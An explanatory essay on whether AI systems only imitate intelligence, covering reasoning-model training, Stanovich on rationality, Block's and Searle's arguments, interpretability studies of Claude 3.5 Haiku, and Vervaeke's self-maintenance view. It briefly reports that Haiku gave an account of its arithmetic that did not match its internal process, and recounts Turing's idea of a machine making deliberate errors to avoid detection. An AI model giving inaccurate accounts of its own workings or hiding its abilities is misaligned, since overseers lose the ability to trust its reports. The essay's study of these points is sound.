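# Imitated intelligence and genuine rationality in AI systems

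## What does it mean to say that an AI only imitates intelligence?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. The strongest ones answer questions, write software and solve mathematics problems at a level that people used to consider a clear sign of intelligence. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists deny that this performance is still such a sign. They think a model's output looks like thought because its makers built it to copy people who think. Others reply that a system that reliably solves new problems is intelligent, whatever its origin.

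Suppose someone gives a model an algebra problem. The model writes several lines, then "Wait, let me check that", goes over a line again, changes a sign and gives the right answer. A person who wrote those words would normally have felt a doubt, looked back and found the slip. Something similar may have happened in the model. But it could also have produced the same text by writing what people write at that point in a worked solution, while the right answer came from some other part of the computation.

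*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that was working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The paper presents this as a model learning to rethink. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, though the paper omits some lines, and the new attempt begins with the same squaring step as the first. The passage is therefore poor evidence of whether the model checked anything.

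### How developers make a language model

Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly. It is awkward to use as an assistant because it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as both patterns occur in documents.

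Instruction training comes next. Developers show the model requests paired with good answers, and often train it further towards the answers that a judge rates higher. The judge can be a person or a model. For one of its scoring systems, DeepSeek-AI collected 66,000 pairs of answers and used one of its existing models to pick the better answer in each pair.

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. DeepSeek-AI applied this directly to a base model, without instruction training first, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model produced 16 answers. A program gave credit for a correct final answer, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. It then compared each answer's reward, rᵢ, with the rewards of the whole group:

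Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, scored as 1 or 0, the right answers get an A of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American competition paper rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The rule scored only the result and layout of the reasoning, not its quality. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for wider use, the company also trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before the reinforcement learning, and added further rounds of both kinds of training afterwards.

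A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one that has learned to write these steps through reinforcement learning. The steps are ordinary output. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so a step can influence the answer, much as a sum on scrap paper can. Whether it does in a given case has to be tested by experiment.

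The word "wait" usually enters a model's output before reinforcement learning begins. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" when tested on 500 mathematics questions. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training histories of many open models. It examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning from base models that lacked the word. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One of these models improved from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every training stage, the word rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training that included written-out reasoning.

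So most of these models took the word "wait" from their training text, but it can still track mistakes. When Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in half-finished solutions, OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the errors and 25.4% of correct steps, up from 47.1% and 19.9% before reinforcement learning. The word had come to track mistakes, though with many false alarms, at least for simple arithmetic slips in one fairly small model.

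### Intelligence and rationality

Here, imitation means producing the outward signs of intelligence because they occur in the human behaviour that a system's makers built it to copy. For example, a toddler who says "please" only because adults say it is imitating. A year later, the child says it to get something, and imitation no longer fully explains the behaviour, even though the child learned the word from adults.

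Intelligence is the capacity to solve problems across many situations, including new ones. Rationality is forming and revising beliefs and choices according to the reasons for them, which includes finding and correcting one's own errors. People conflate the two in ordinary speech. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career distinguishing them, and the critics of language models rely on this distinction.

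Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define rational thinking as acting suitably given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. Intelligence tests do not measure either directly. Their best-known illustration is a puzzle by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The correct answer is 5 pence. Nearly everyone who gets it wrong, including many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, can do the arithmetic but did not check their answer.

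The distinction between intelligence and rationality is useful in practice because intelligent people don't reliably check their first responses. Across a range of tasks in probability and scientific reasoning, Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and good performance at roughly .20 to .35, which means that differences in intelligence account for about 4% to 12% of the differences in performance. They found almost no relation between intelligence and myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side. In one experiment, 78.4% of subjects wanted the United States to ban a German car that was unusually deadly to people in other vehicles. A second group read the same statistics about an American car in Germany, and only 51.4% wanted Germany to ban it. The gap was as large among subjects above the median in intelligence as among those below it.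 More intelligent people tend to do better when the instructions warn them to set their opinions aside, but this advantage tends to disappear without the warning. Intelligence seems to help people override a first response once they know they should, but to help much less with noticing the need.

The size of the separation between rationality and intelligence is open to dispute. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people a battery of tests and estimated a common factor for each ability, which removes much of the noise in single tests. The two factors correlated at .54, well above .20 to .35, but this still leaves about 70% of the variation in rationality unexplained by intelligence. It is fair to say that intelligent people are modestly less prone to some biases. They are as prone as other people to only a few, including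 myside bias.

Something like this separation may exist in machines. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 short management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant feature, such as a stray number. It measured bias as the shift in a model's choice between the two versions. Reasoning models shifted slightly more than comparable models without a reasoning phase, but the difference was only 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. For anchoring, the pull of a stray number, a one-line instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced the bias on all five relevant items, although five items are too few to establish the effect (p = .057). This looks rather like Stanovich's pattern, in which a warning reduces bias but extra capacity does not.

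The study is limited evidence, because its models date from 2025 or earlier and one of them used only about 117 reasoning tokens however many it was allowed. Anchoring was also the only one of the six biases that ran in the same direction as in humans. Four of the others ran in the opposite direction in every model, though reliably only for framing. This fits poorly with the idea that models simply reproduce human habits. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the familiar errors on classic bias tests. This is progress of some kind, but the bat-and-ball puzzle is widely available online, so a model can correctly answer 5 pence because the puzzle was in its training data, even if it has no disposition to check its answers.

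### Simulated and synthetic diamonds

If a model falls short of rationality in some respect, the gap may be one of degree or of kind. Enough improvement in the model's existing abilities would close a gap of degree but not a gap of kind.

The philosopher John Haugeland illustrated the point in 1985 with diamonds. A simulated diamond is glass or zirconia cut to sparkle like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a laboratory, but it is a real diamond, with carbon atoms in the same crystal arrangement as in a natural stone. Better cutting makes glass more deceptive but never turns it into diamond, so the two differ in kind, whereas a cloudy synthetic diamond differs from a clear one only in degree. By the same distinction, an intelligence that engineers made could still be real. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, prefers the word "synthetic" to "artificial" for this reason. He argues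 that a program that composes in the style of Bach is writing music, not merely simulating writing it, however bad the music may be.

It is easy to confuse a thing's origin with its composition. According to Nautilus' *Authenticity in the Age of the Fake*, General Electric's laboratory diamonds were perfect chemical replicas of natural ones, yet at the time of that article artificial stones made up only 2% of sales of diamonds for jewellery. Buyers cared where a stone came from, even though its chemistry was the same. Likewise, that a model learned from human text is a fact about its origin, and a further argument is needed to show that what the model now does is defective.

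The analogy fails in one important respect, because there is no agreed account of what makes intelligence or rationality genuine, whereas everyone agrees on what makes a diamond a diamond and a laboratory can test for it. Rapaport thinks the right computation would be enough, so a machine that carries out the steps of logical reasoning really reasons. His opponents think something else is needed, but they disagree about what.

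### Three different complaints

Saying that an AI only imitates intelligence can mean that it lacks an ability, that it has the ability but achieves it by the wrong means, or that nothing matters to it. Each claim needs different evidence, and much confusion comes from answering one claim with evidence about another.

The complaint that the model cannot check its work implies that, in the algebra case, it did no checking and got the right answer by luck or memory. Performance is direct evidence on this if the test uses new problems, includes errors planted by the experimenter, and gives no hint in the instructions that a check is due. The complaint applies to a particular model at a particular date. A better model may pass next year, which would show that the shortfall was one of degree. Anyone who claims that no such model will ever pass needs a reason beyond the failures so far. The type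 of failure matters too. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes errors that arise because a model lacks some basic human skill from errors that reproduce a human bias. Only the first kind points to a missing ability, since a copied bias looks more like the result of imitating people too closely.

Critics who complain about means accept a model's results but object to how it reached them. For example, the model may get the algebra right but have settled on the answer before writing the check, or have retrieved a near-identical solution from training. High scores cannot refute this complaint, but evidence about the process can bear on it. That evidence includes whether the answer changes when an experimenter alters or deletes the written check, what the network's internal activity shows, and which training stage produced the behaviour. An unusual process is not necessarily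 a wrong one. Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* explains that the philosopher Jack Copeland distinguishes a simulation that lacks essential features of the original from one that matches the original exactly and differs only in how it was produced. Critics therefore have to show that the missing step is essential. Often the most convincing way to do this is to find a problem on which the shortcut fails, which turns the complaint back into one about ability.

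Another objection is that nothing matters to the model. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke calls such a performance a pantomime. In *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke (2025) grants that language models have some general intelligence but denies that they care about anything. He places caring at the core of rationality and connects it with the way living things maintain themselves. Someone who agrees with him could accept that the model found its own mistake and that the written check changed the answer, but still say that the model had no stake in being right. Neither test scores nor the causal role of the check would change that person's mind. Observations can count for or against this view only once we have an account of what it is for something to matter to a system. Relevant observations might then include whether the system keeps correcting itself when no reward depends on it, or whether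 its continued existence depends on what it does. The model's statement that it cares about the answer is weak evidence either way, because the model learned from text in which people often write such sentences.

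## Can a system behave intelligently without being intelligent?

Anyone who objects to how a language model gets its answers assumes that the method matters, which is controversial. If a machine can hold any conversation as sensibly as a person can, perhaps it is intelligent whatever method it uses. Philosophers were arguing about this decades before language models existed, and much of the argument goes back to a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing.

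### Turing's test of conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He avoided defining "machine" and "think" because, if the answer depended on how people use those words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This is a modest standard, since guessing gives a 50% chance.

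Turing's game rewards imitation as well as ability. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would expose it. A machine that thinks in an unfamiliar way might also fail the game. Turing accepts this because he cares about what passing would show.

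Turing also had an answer for people who suspect a machine of reciting. Examiners already use a version of the game, the oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines an examiner asking a poet why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. The poet replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had dismissed a machine's signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance". Turing took him to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on, and a single recording could not answer the follow-up questions.

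Researchers disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks the dispute is badly framed because there is no single test to pass, only many Turing-like tests with different rules. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A casual user may never notice anything unhuman about a model, while an expert who knows its weaknesses may notice quickly. Rapaport concludes that whether people consider a model intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. This is sensible advice for anyone worried about public trust in these systems, but it doesn't address whether people are right to consider them intelligent.

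### Block's machine

The best-known argument that even a perfect performance could mislead comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He starts by making the test harder to criticise. Human judges are too easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge. He considers the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever, including remarks that nobody happens to make. Then he describes a machine that has this capacity:

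1. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. A large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. To make the responses convincing, they imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. The programmers put the list on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
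4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

This machine would pass Turing's oral examination, because the tape also contains the follow-up questions and their answers. But it only matches strings of letters, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

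Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but he does not require the process to be like ours. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, and psychologists then found that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His machine example rules out only one kind of process. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more.

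Block adds in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy. Copying is therefore not its fundamental defect, and its origin does not settle whether it is intelligent.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument. He holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had anticipated some gaps in that behaviour and replied that people have similar ones. A machine with last year's tapes could not discuss this week's news, but neither could an intelligent castaway. The machine would run out of tape after an hour, but people also eventually die or stop making sense.

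A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block replies that he is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if an exception is even conceivable. That reply works, but it limits what the argument can show about real systems. If such a tape cannot exist, sensible answers to a wide range of unexpected questions are still good evidence of a richer process. Block's machine shows that this evidence is not proof, and that looking inside the system could overturn it.

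### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that no program, however sophisticated, is enough for understanding. This claim is broader than Block's example, which counts against only one very crude program. Searle had in mind software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, even though that was not in the story.

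Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to send out when certain symbols come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he sends out answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program does not understand the story either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

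The main reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders reply that he would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and whether that is a good reason is what is in dispute.

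Searle is right that his opponents cannot simply appeal to the quality of the answers. But in his reply he assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing in the man does, which is doubtful. People are unaware of much that goes on inside them. Someone who recognises a friend's face cannot say how, though some process in the brain distinguishes that face from thousands of others. The man's sincere report that the symbols mean nothing to him is therefore weak evidence about the process he is carrying out.

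Block, who used similar examples himself, warned that intuitions about little people inside machines are too easy to manipulate to be relied on alone. He thought that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent and others are not, depending on how their internal states affect one another. Research into a language model's internal workings could therefore count for or against its intelligence. Searle disagreed, holding that no discovery about the program could ever show that a machine understands, because understanding requires causal powers equal to those of a brain.

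### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made a similar complaint about language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model trained only on the forms has no access to the meanings. They infer that the model produces text without any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's mind. They describe it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They call it a "stochastic parrot" because it repeats language without understanding it, in combinations governed by chance.

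"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" explains why text from a language model seems meaningful. People understand each other by working out what a speaker believes and intends, and they cannot help doing the same with text that has no speaker. The paper gives the example of GPT-3, a model from 2020, which continued a set of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group with a fluent account of its leader's career. It also cites experiments that removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and showed that models had relied on them.

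The phrase "stochastic parrot" has since become a slogan about AI in general. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post from May 2026, Bender denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot". She meant to describe what language models do when people use them to produce text.

The 2021 argument contains two claims that need separate answers. The first is that nothing can learn meaning from form alone. Like Searle's argument, this claim depends on a theory of meaning, so experiments on a model's internal workings will not settle it for someone who holds that theory. The second is that a language model stitches together sequences it has seen, without any representation of what the text is about. This claim describes a mechanism, so researchers can check whether a particular model works that way.

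### Why a language model cannot be a lookup table

From the outside, a language model resembles Block's machine. It takes in the conversation so far and returns a sensible continuation. A simple count shows that it cannot be the same inside. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each of the 20 positions in a 20-word string can hold any of them, so the number of possible strings is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰,

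which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Allow a model 10 trillion adjustable numbers, or 10¹³, which is generous. There would still be 10⁶⁷ strings for every number.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so this comparison makes the table look larger than it needs to be. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, quite arbitrarily as he says, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With that figure, a table with one entry per sentence comes much closer to fitting in the model. If each of the model's numbers takes up 16 bits, the model holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the table would be about six times too big even if every entry were just a yes or no. But two sentences in a row give 10³⁰ combinations, and the 100 sentences in Block's hour give 10¹⁵⁰⁰, which is too many for any model to store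 a separate reply to each.

A model must therefore compute most of its replies, even if it has memorised the answers to common questions. But computing replies is not much of an achievement by itself, since Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program did it too. As Block noticed, real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a fairly small stock of conversations and what he calls a "bag of tricks".

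Block also describes a computer that uses a complete theory of someone's psychology to calculate what that person would say. This computer needs no giant table, but Block still suspects that it does not think the person's thoughts. A language model is much closer to this machine than to the tape machine, because its basic training is in predicting what people write. Block admits that his argument here is only a sketch. It has a weakness, because predicting what a good mathematician will write next can require solving the mathematician's problem. In that case, making the prediction involves doing the mathematics, whatever the system's purpose. The question is then how the model arrives at the prediction.

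### How a model adds

Addition is a good test case because researchers know what a general procedure for it would be. A child who has only memorised some sums gets stuck on a new one, but adding in columns works for numbers of any length.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined how several open models do arithmetic. To find the components that affect arithmetic, the researchers ran a model on two different sums, copied one component's activity from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed. They then recorded which numbers activated individual neurons, the small units that make up the network, and which answers each neuron made more likely. Many of the important neurons followed narrow rules of thumb. One might respond when the first number falls in a certain range, another when the result fits a certain pattern of digits.

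For example, one neuron raises the probability of the answers 5, 05 and 005, and the researchers classified it as responding to results from 4 to 6. It is imprecise, since 948 and 891 are also among the ten numbers whose probability it raises most. But the model does not depend on any single neuron. Each rule adds some probability to many candidate answers, and the right answer usually ends up with the most. If one rule applies to numbers in the nineties and another to numbers ending in 5, both add to the probability of 95. The researchers concluded that the models were using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

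That sounds uncomfortably like Block's bag of tricks. But the psychiatrist program's tricks hide its failure to deal with the question, while the arithmetic rules together produce the correct answer, even to sums the model has not seen. However, unlike adding in columns, the rules may not work for much larger numbers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by their employer, Anthropic. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so they trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using clearer units called features. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, a method they call circuit tracing. They tested the result by weakening or strengthening features in the original model and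 observing the effect on its output.

When Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two paths at the same time. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, using features that act like entries in a table of single-digit sums. A sum that lies between, say, 88 and 97 and ends in 5 must be 95.

The model does contain a lookup table, but the table is small and does only part of the addition. A hundred entries are enough to give the last digit of the sum of any two whole numbers, however long they are. People also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, and we don't usually take this as evidence that they cannot add. The same features were also active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as citations in which the model could predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. This suggests that the model had learned something it could reuse, not just a collection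 of sums.

When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. This explanation imitates how people describe adding and does not match what happened inside the model, so anyone who judged Haiku's arithmetic by it would have got the mechanism wrong. But no programmer wrote the two-path method that Haiku used to calculate the sum. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, explains that models learn their own strategies during training.

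### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a way to test whether a model that produces one token at a time ever looks further ahead. A writer who chooses each word only to follow the one before may reach the end of a line with no rhyme available, so it helps to choose the rhyme early and write towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a first line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model's line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added features for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this did not rhyme. The word chosen for the end of the line therefore influenced the words before it.

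Haiku had represented a word it had not yet written and shaped the line to reach it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it strings words together haphazardly. But the plan covered only a few words, and the experiment does not show that the model can plan a long argument this way. It also does not refute the claim that form alone can never give meaning, since someone who holds that view will say that Haiku planned a form.

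The circuit-tracing evidence is also incomplete. The second network is an imperfect copy of the original, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku is a small model by current standards, and stronger ones may add numbers differently. Reasoning models can also write a long sum out in columns, so the written procedure may be fully general even if the network handles each small step with rules of thumb.

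Whether a bag of heuristics amounts to a general procedure depends on what range of problems it handles and what happens when it fails. A person who adds by estimating the sum and recalling its last digit can switch to column addition when the numbers get long, and can use the estimate to catch a mistake in the columns. Haiku combines the results of its two paths to produce an answer, which is different from comparing them to find a mistake.

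## Why would rationality require a system that maintains itself?

John Vervaeke thinks that a system can't be rational, however good its answers are, unless it can worry about being wrong. People who add up a long column of figures twice usually do so because they have this worry. Nothing in the research on Haiku suggests that the model had it when it added 36 and 59. Vervaeke thinks all caring, including caring about the truth, starts with living things having to keep themselves alive, which makes some things good for them and others bad.

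Vervaeke presented this argument in a video essay in spring 2023 and discussed it again in a recorded conversation, *Voices with Vervaeke*, around the time the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google. The argument builds on an older theory. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argued that every branch of cognitive science has to explain how a mind picks out what is relevant, and that this ability is becoming the criterion for what counts as cognitive.

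The argument runs as follows:

1. To solve problems in the real world, a system has to pick out the few things that are relevant from the vast number that are not.
2. Nothing is relevant in itself. Things are relevant to something that has needs.
3. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has needs of its own.
4. A system with no needs of its own cannot care about anything, so it cannot care about truth or worry about deceiving itself.
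5. A rational system must care about truth and worry about deceiving itself.
6. Language models do not make or maintain themselves.
7. Therefore, language models are not rational.

Vervaeke also lists consciousness among the requirements for rationality, but the argument works without it. The conclusion follows from premises 3 to 6 alone. The first two premises connect needs with thinking, but they create a difficulty for him. Language models clearly solve some problems, so by his own account they must be picking out what is relevant, although he denies that they have needs. He replies that people have already done most of this work, and the models copy the results. He calls what the models do a "pantomime" of relevance realization.

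### Picking out what is relevant

In 1984 Daniel Dennett told a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after it finishes proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They program a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it sits outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore until the bomb explodes.

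This is a version of the frame problem. The philosopher Seager prefers the name "generalized frame problem" because it covers many puzzles that all depend on whether one thing is relevant to another. Vervaeke calls the ability that Dennett's robots lack "relevance realization".

Vervaeke argues in *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing* that explicit reasoning cannot supply this ability, because reasoning already depends on it. "Today will be windy" has endless logical implications, and which ones a person should draw depends on whether they plan to sail, fly a kite or stay in and watch films. Rules have a similar limitation. "Be kind" requires different behaviour towards a child than towards a stranger. If we add rules about when each behaviour applies, we need further rules for applying those, so at some point a person has to see what the situation calls for without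 consulting a rule.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that cognition is not computation at all. It starts from well-defined problems, such as chess, which have a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves. Even in these problems, the possibilities multiply quickly. With 30 legal moves at each turn, ten turns allow 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences. Problem-solvers therefore use rules of thumb. But to choose a suitable one, a solver must already have recognised what sort of situation it is in, and so which features matter. Treating that recognition as another well-defined problem doesn't help, because the new problem needs its own list of possibilities, and so on without end. Nor could anyone list all the relevant features in advance, since what is relevant in different situations has no property in common.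 The paper concludes that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization but never capture all of it.

The regress is a serious problem for a system that must search explicitly for what is relevant before it does anything else. Organisms avoid it because evolution has left them with mechanisms that respond to some things and not to others. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives the example of a bacterium that distinguishes nutrients from toxins in this way. Training can stop the regress in a neural network too. It leaves the network with connections that respond strongly to some parts of a text and weakly to others, so the network does not first have to list everything it will ignore. Vervaeke partly agrees. He says language models carry out one dimension of relevance realization, the trade-off between compressing many cases into a general pattern and keeping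 what is particular to each, but he thinks they lack most of the others.

Jaeger and colleagues would reply that a program is still confined to a "small world", in which its designers have fixed every element in advance, while organisms live in a "large world" that nobody has catalogued. A language model does use a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but the alphabet is fixed too, and that has never limited what people can write about. Nobody fully understands how organisms judge what is relevant, so it is also too early to be confident that algorithms can't. *What active inference still can't do*, an article about a recent attempt to explain relevance, says it is generally accepted that no comprehensive explanation exists. Even if no algorithm fully captures relevance, one might still do as well as people, who often overlook relevant things.

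### Relevant to whom?

Vervaeke's example of the windy day shows that relevance depends on a goal, which is not quite the same as a need. An accountant can tell which of a client's receipts matter for the tax return, even though the client is the one who needs the refund. In chess, a threat to the queen is relevant to winning whether or not either player needs to win. If relevance to a task is enough for solving problems, a system can be intelligent without having any needs, as long as someone gives it a task.

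Vervaeke and Jaeger would say that the accountant is a poor example because she took the job to meet her own needs. They think assigned goals can always be traced back to someone who wants something. That may well be true of where goals come from, but it does not show that the system carrying out the task must also want something.

Vervaeke describes several ways in which models borrow relevance from people. People write about what they find worth mentioning, so over billions of documents their sense of what matters turns into statistical relations between words. Their attention has also organised the internet, where developers get the text. Human judges then rate the model's answers. Another example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Too little randomness makes the text repetitive, and too much makes it strange. According to Vervaeke, developers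 had no theory of thinking to guide this setting, so they tried different values until people liked the result, at about 0.8.

So, he says, the success of language models can't explain relevance realization, which the models presuppose. This is a fair point about explanation, since studying a system trained on the results doesn't show us how people first came to find things relevant. It is a weaker point about what a model can do. People chose the mathematics problems for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and wrote the program that scored its answers, so the goal was theirs. But the model had to learn for itself which steps helped to reach that goal, and in doing so it could go beyond the judgments in its training text.

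A model does sometimes select what is relevant, so the charge of pantomime has to mean that nothing is relevant *to the model*, because nothing is at stake for it.

### Needs of one's own

Autopoiesis, the strong form of self-maintenance found in living cells, is Vervaeke's condition for having something at stake. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which can fold and assemble into working parts only because the chemistry inside the cell is right. The cell keeps it right by controlling what crosses its membrane, which is one of the parts it has made. Each process depends on the others, and if they all stop, the cell falls apart. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its own parts.

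According to Jaeger and colleagues, goals begin with self-maintenance. An organism's first goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Some things are therefore good or bad for the organism, whether or not it can think about them. In the conversation, Vervaeke connects this with a proposal by the physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert that information is meaningful to a system when the system depends on it to keep existing.

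Jaeger's 2023 paper contrasts computers with living cells. Anyone can store a program, delete it and load it again without affecting how well it runs, and the program does no work to persist. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell the two depend on each other, because genes carry the instructions for the enzymes that read the genes. Jaeger concludes that a program's goals always come from outside, that a language model will never set its own, and that "algorithmic mimicry" would be a better name for artificial intelligence.

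In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro objects to the label "mimicry", comparing it with Thomas Jefferson's dismissal of the enslaved African poet Phillis Wheatley, whose work Jefferson attributed to an "ape of genius" that could only imitate. Gilestro worries that critics who have decided in advance who can think will call any performance mimicry. The comparison is a good warning against judging by labels, but it doesn't refute Jaeger, who thinks the program lacks the organisation that produces goals, however well it performs.

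The most developed answer comes from philosophers who trace purposes to selection. Ruth Millikan, who worked out the best-known version in the 1980s, held that a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why things of that kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping because that is why animals with hearts survived. The same idea gives a standard for error. Bees dance as they do because earlier dances led other bees to nectar, so a dance that points to the wrong field is mistaken.

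Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this idea to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Training changes a network's internal states and keeps the changes that improve its results. If a state survives because it tracked some fact about the world, tracking that fact is its function, and the state is in error when it doesn't. Reinforcement learning fits this description particularly well, because it strengthens whatever produced the better answers. On this view, a model doesn't need to maintain itself to have standards that it can meet or fail to meet.

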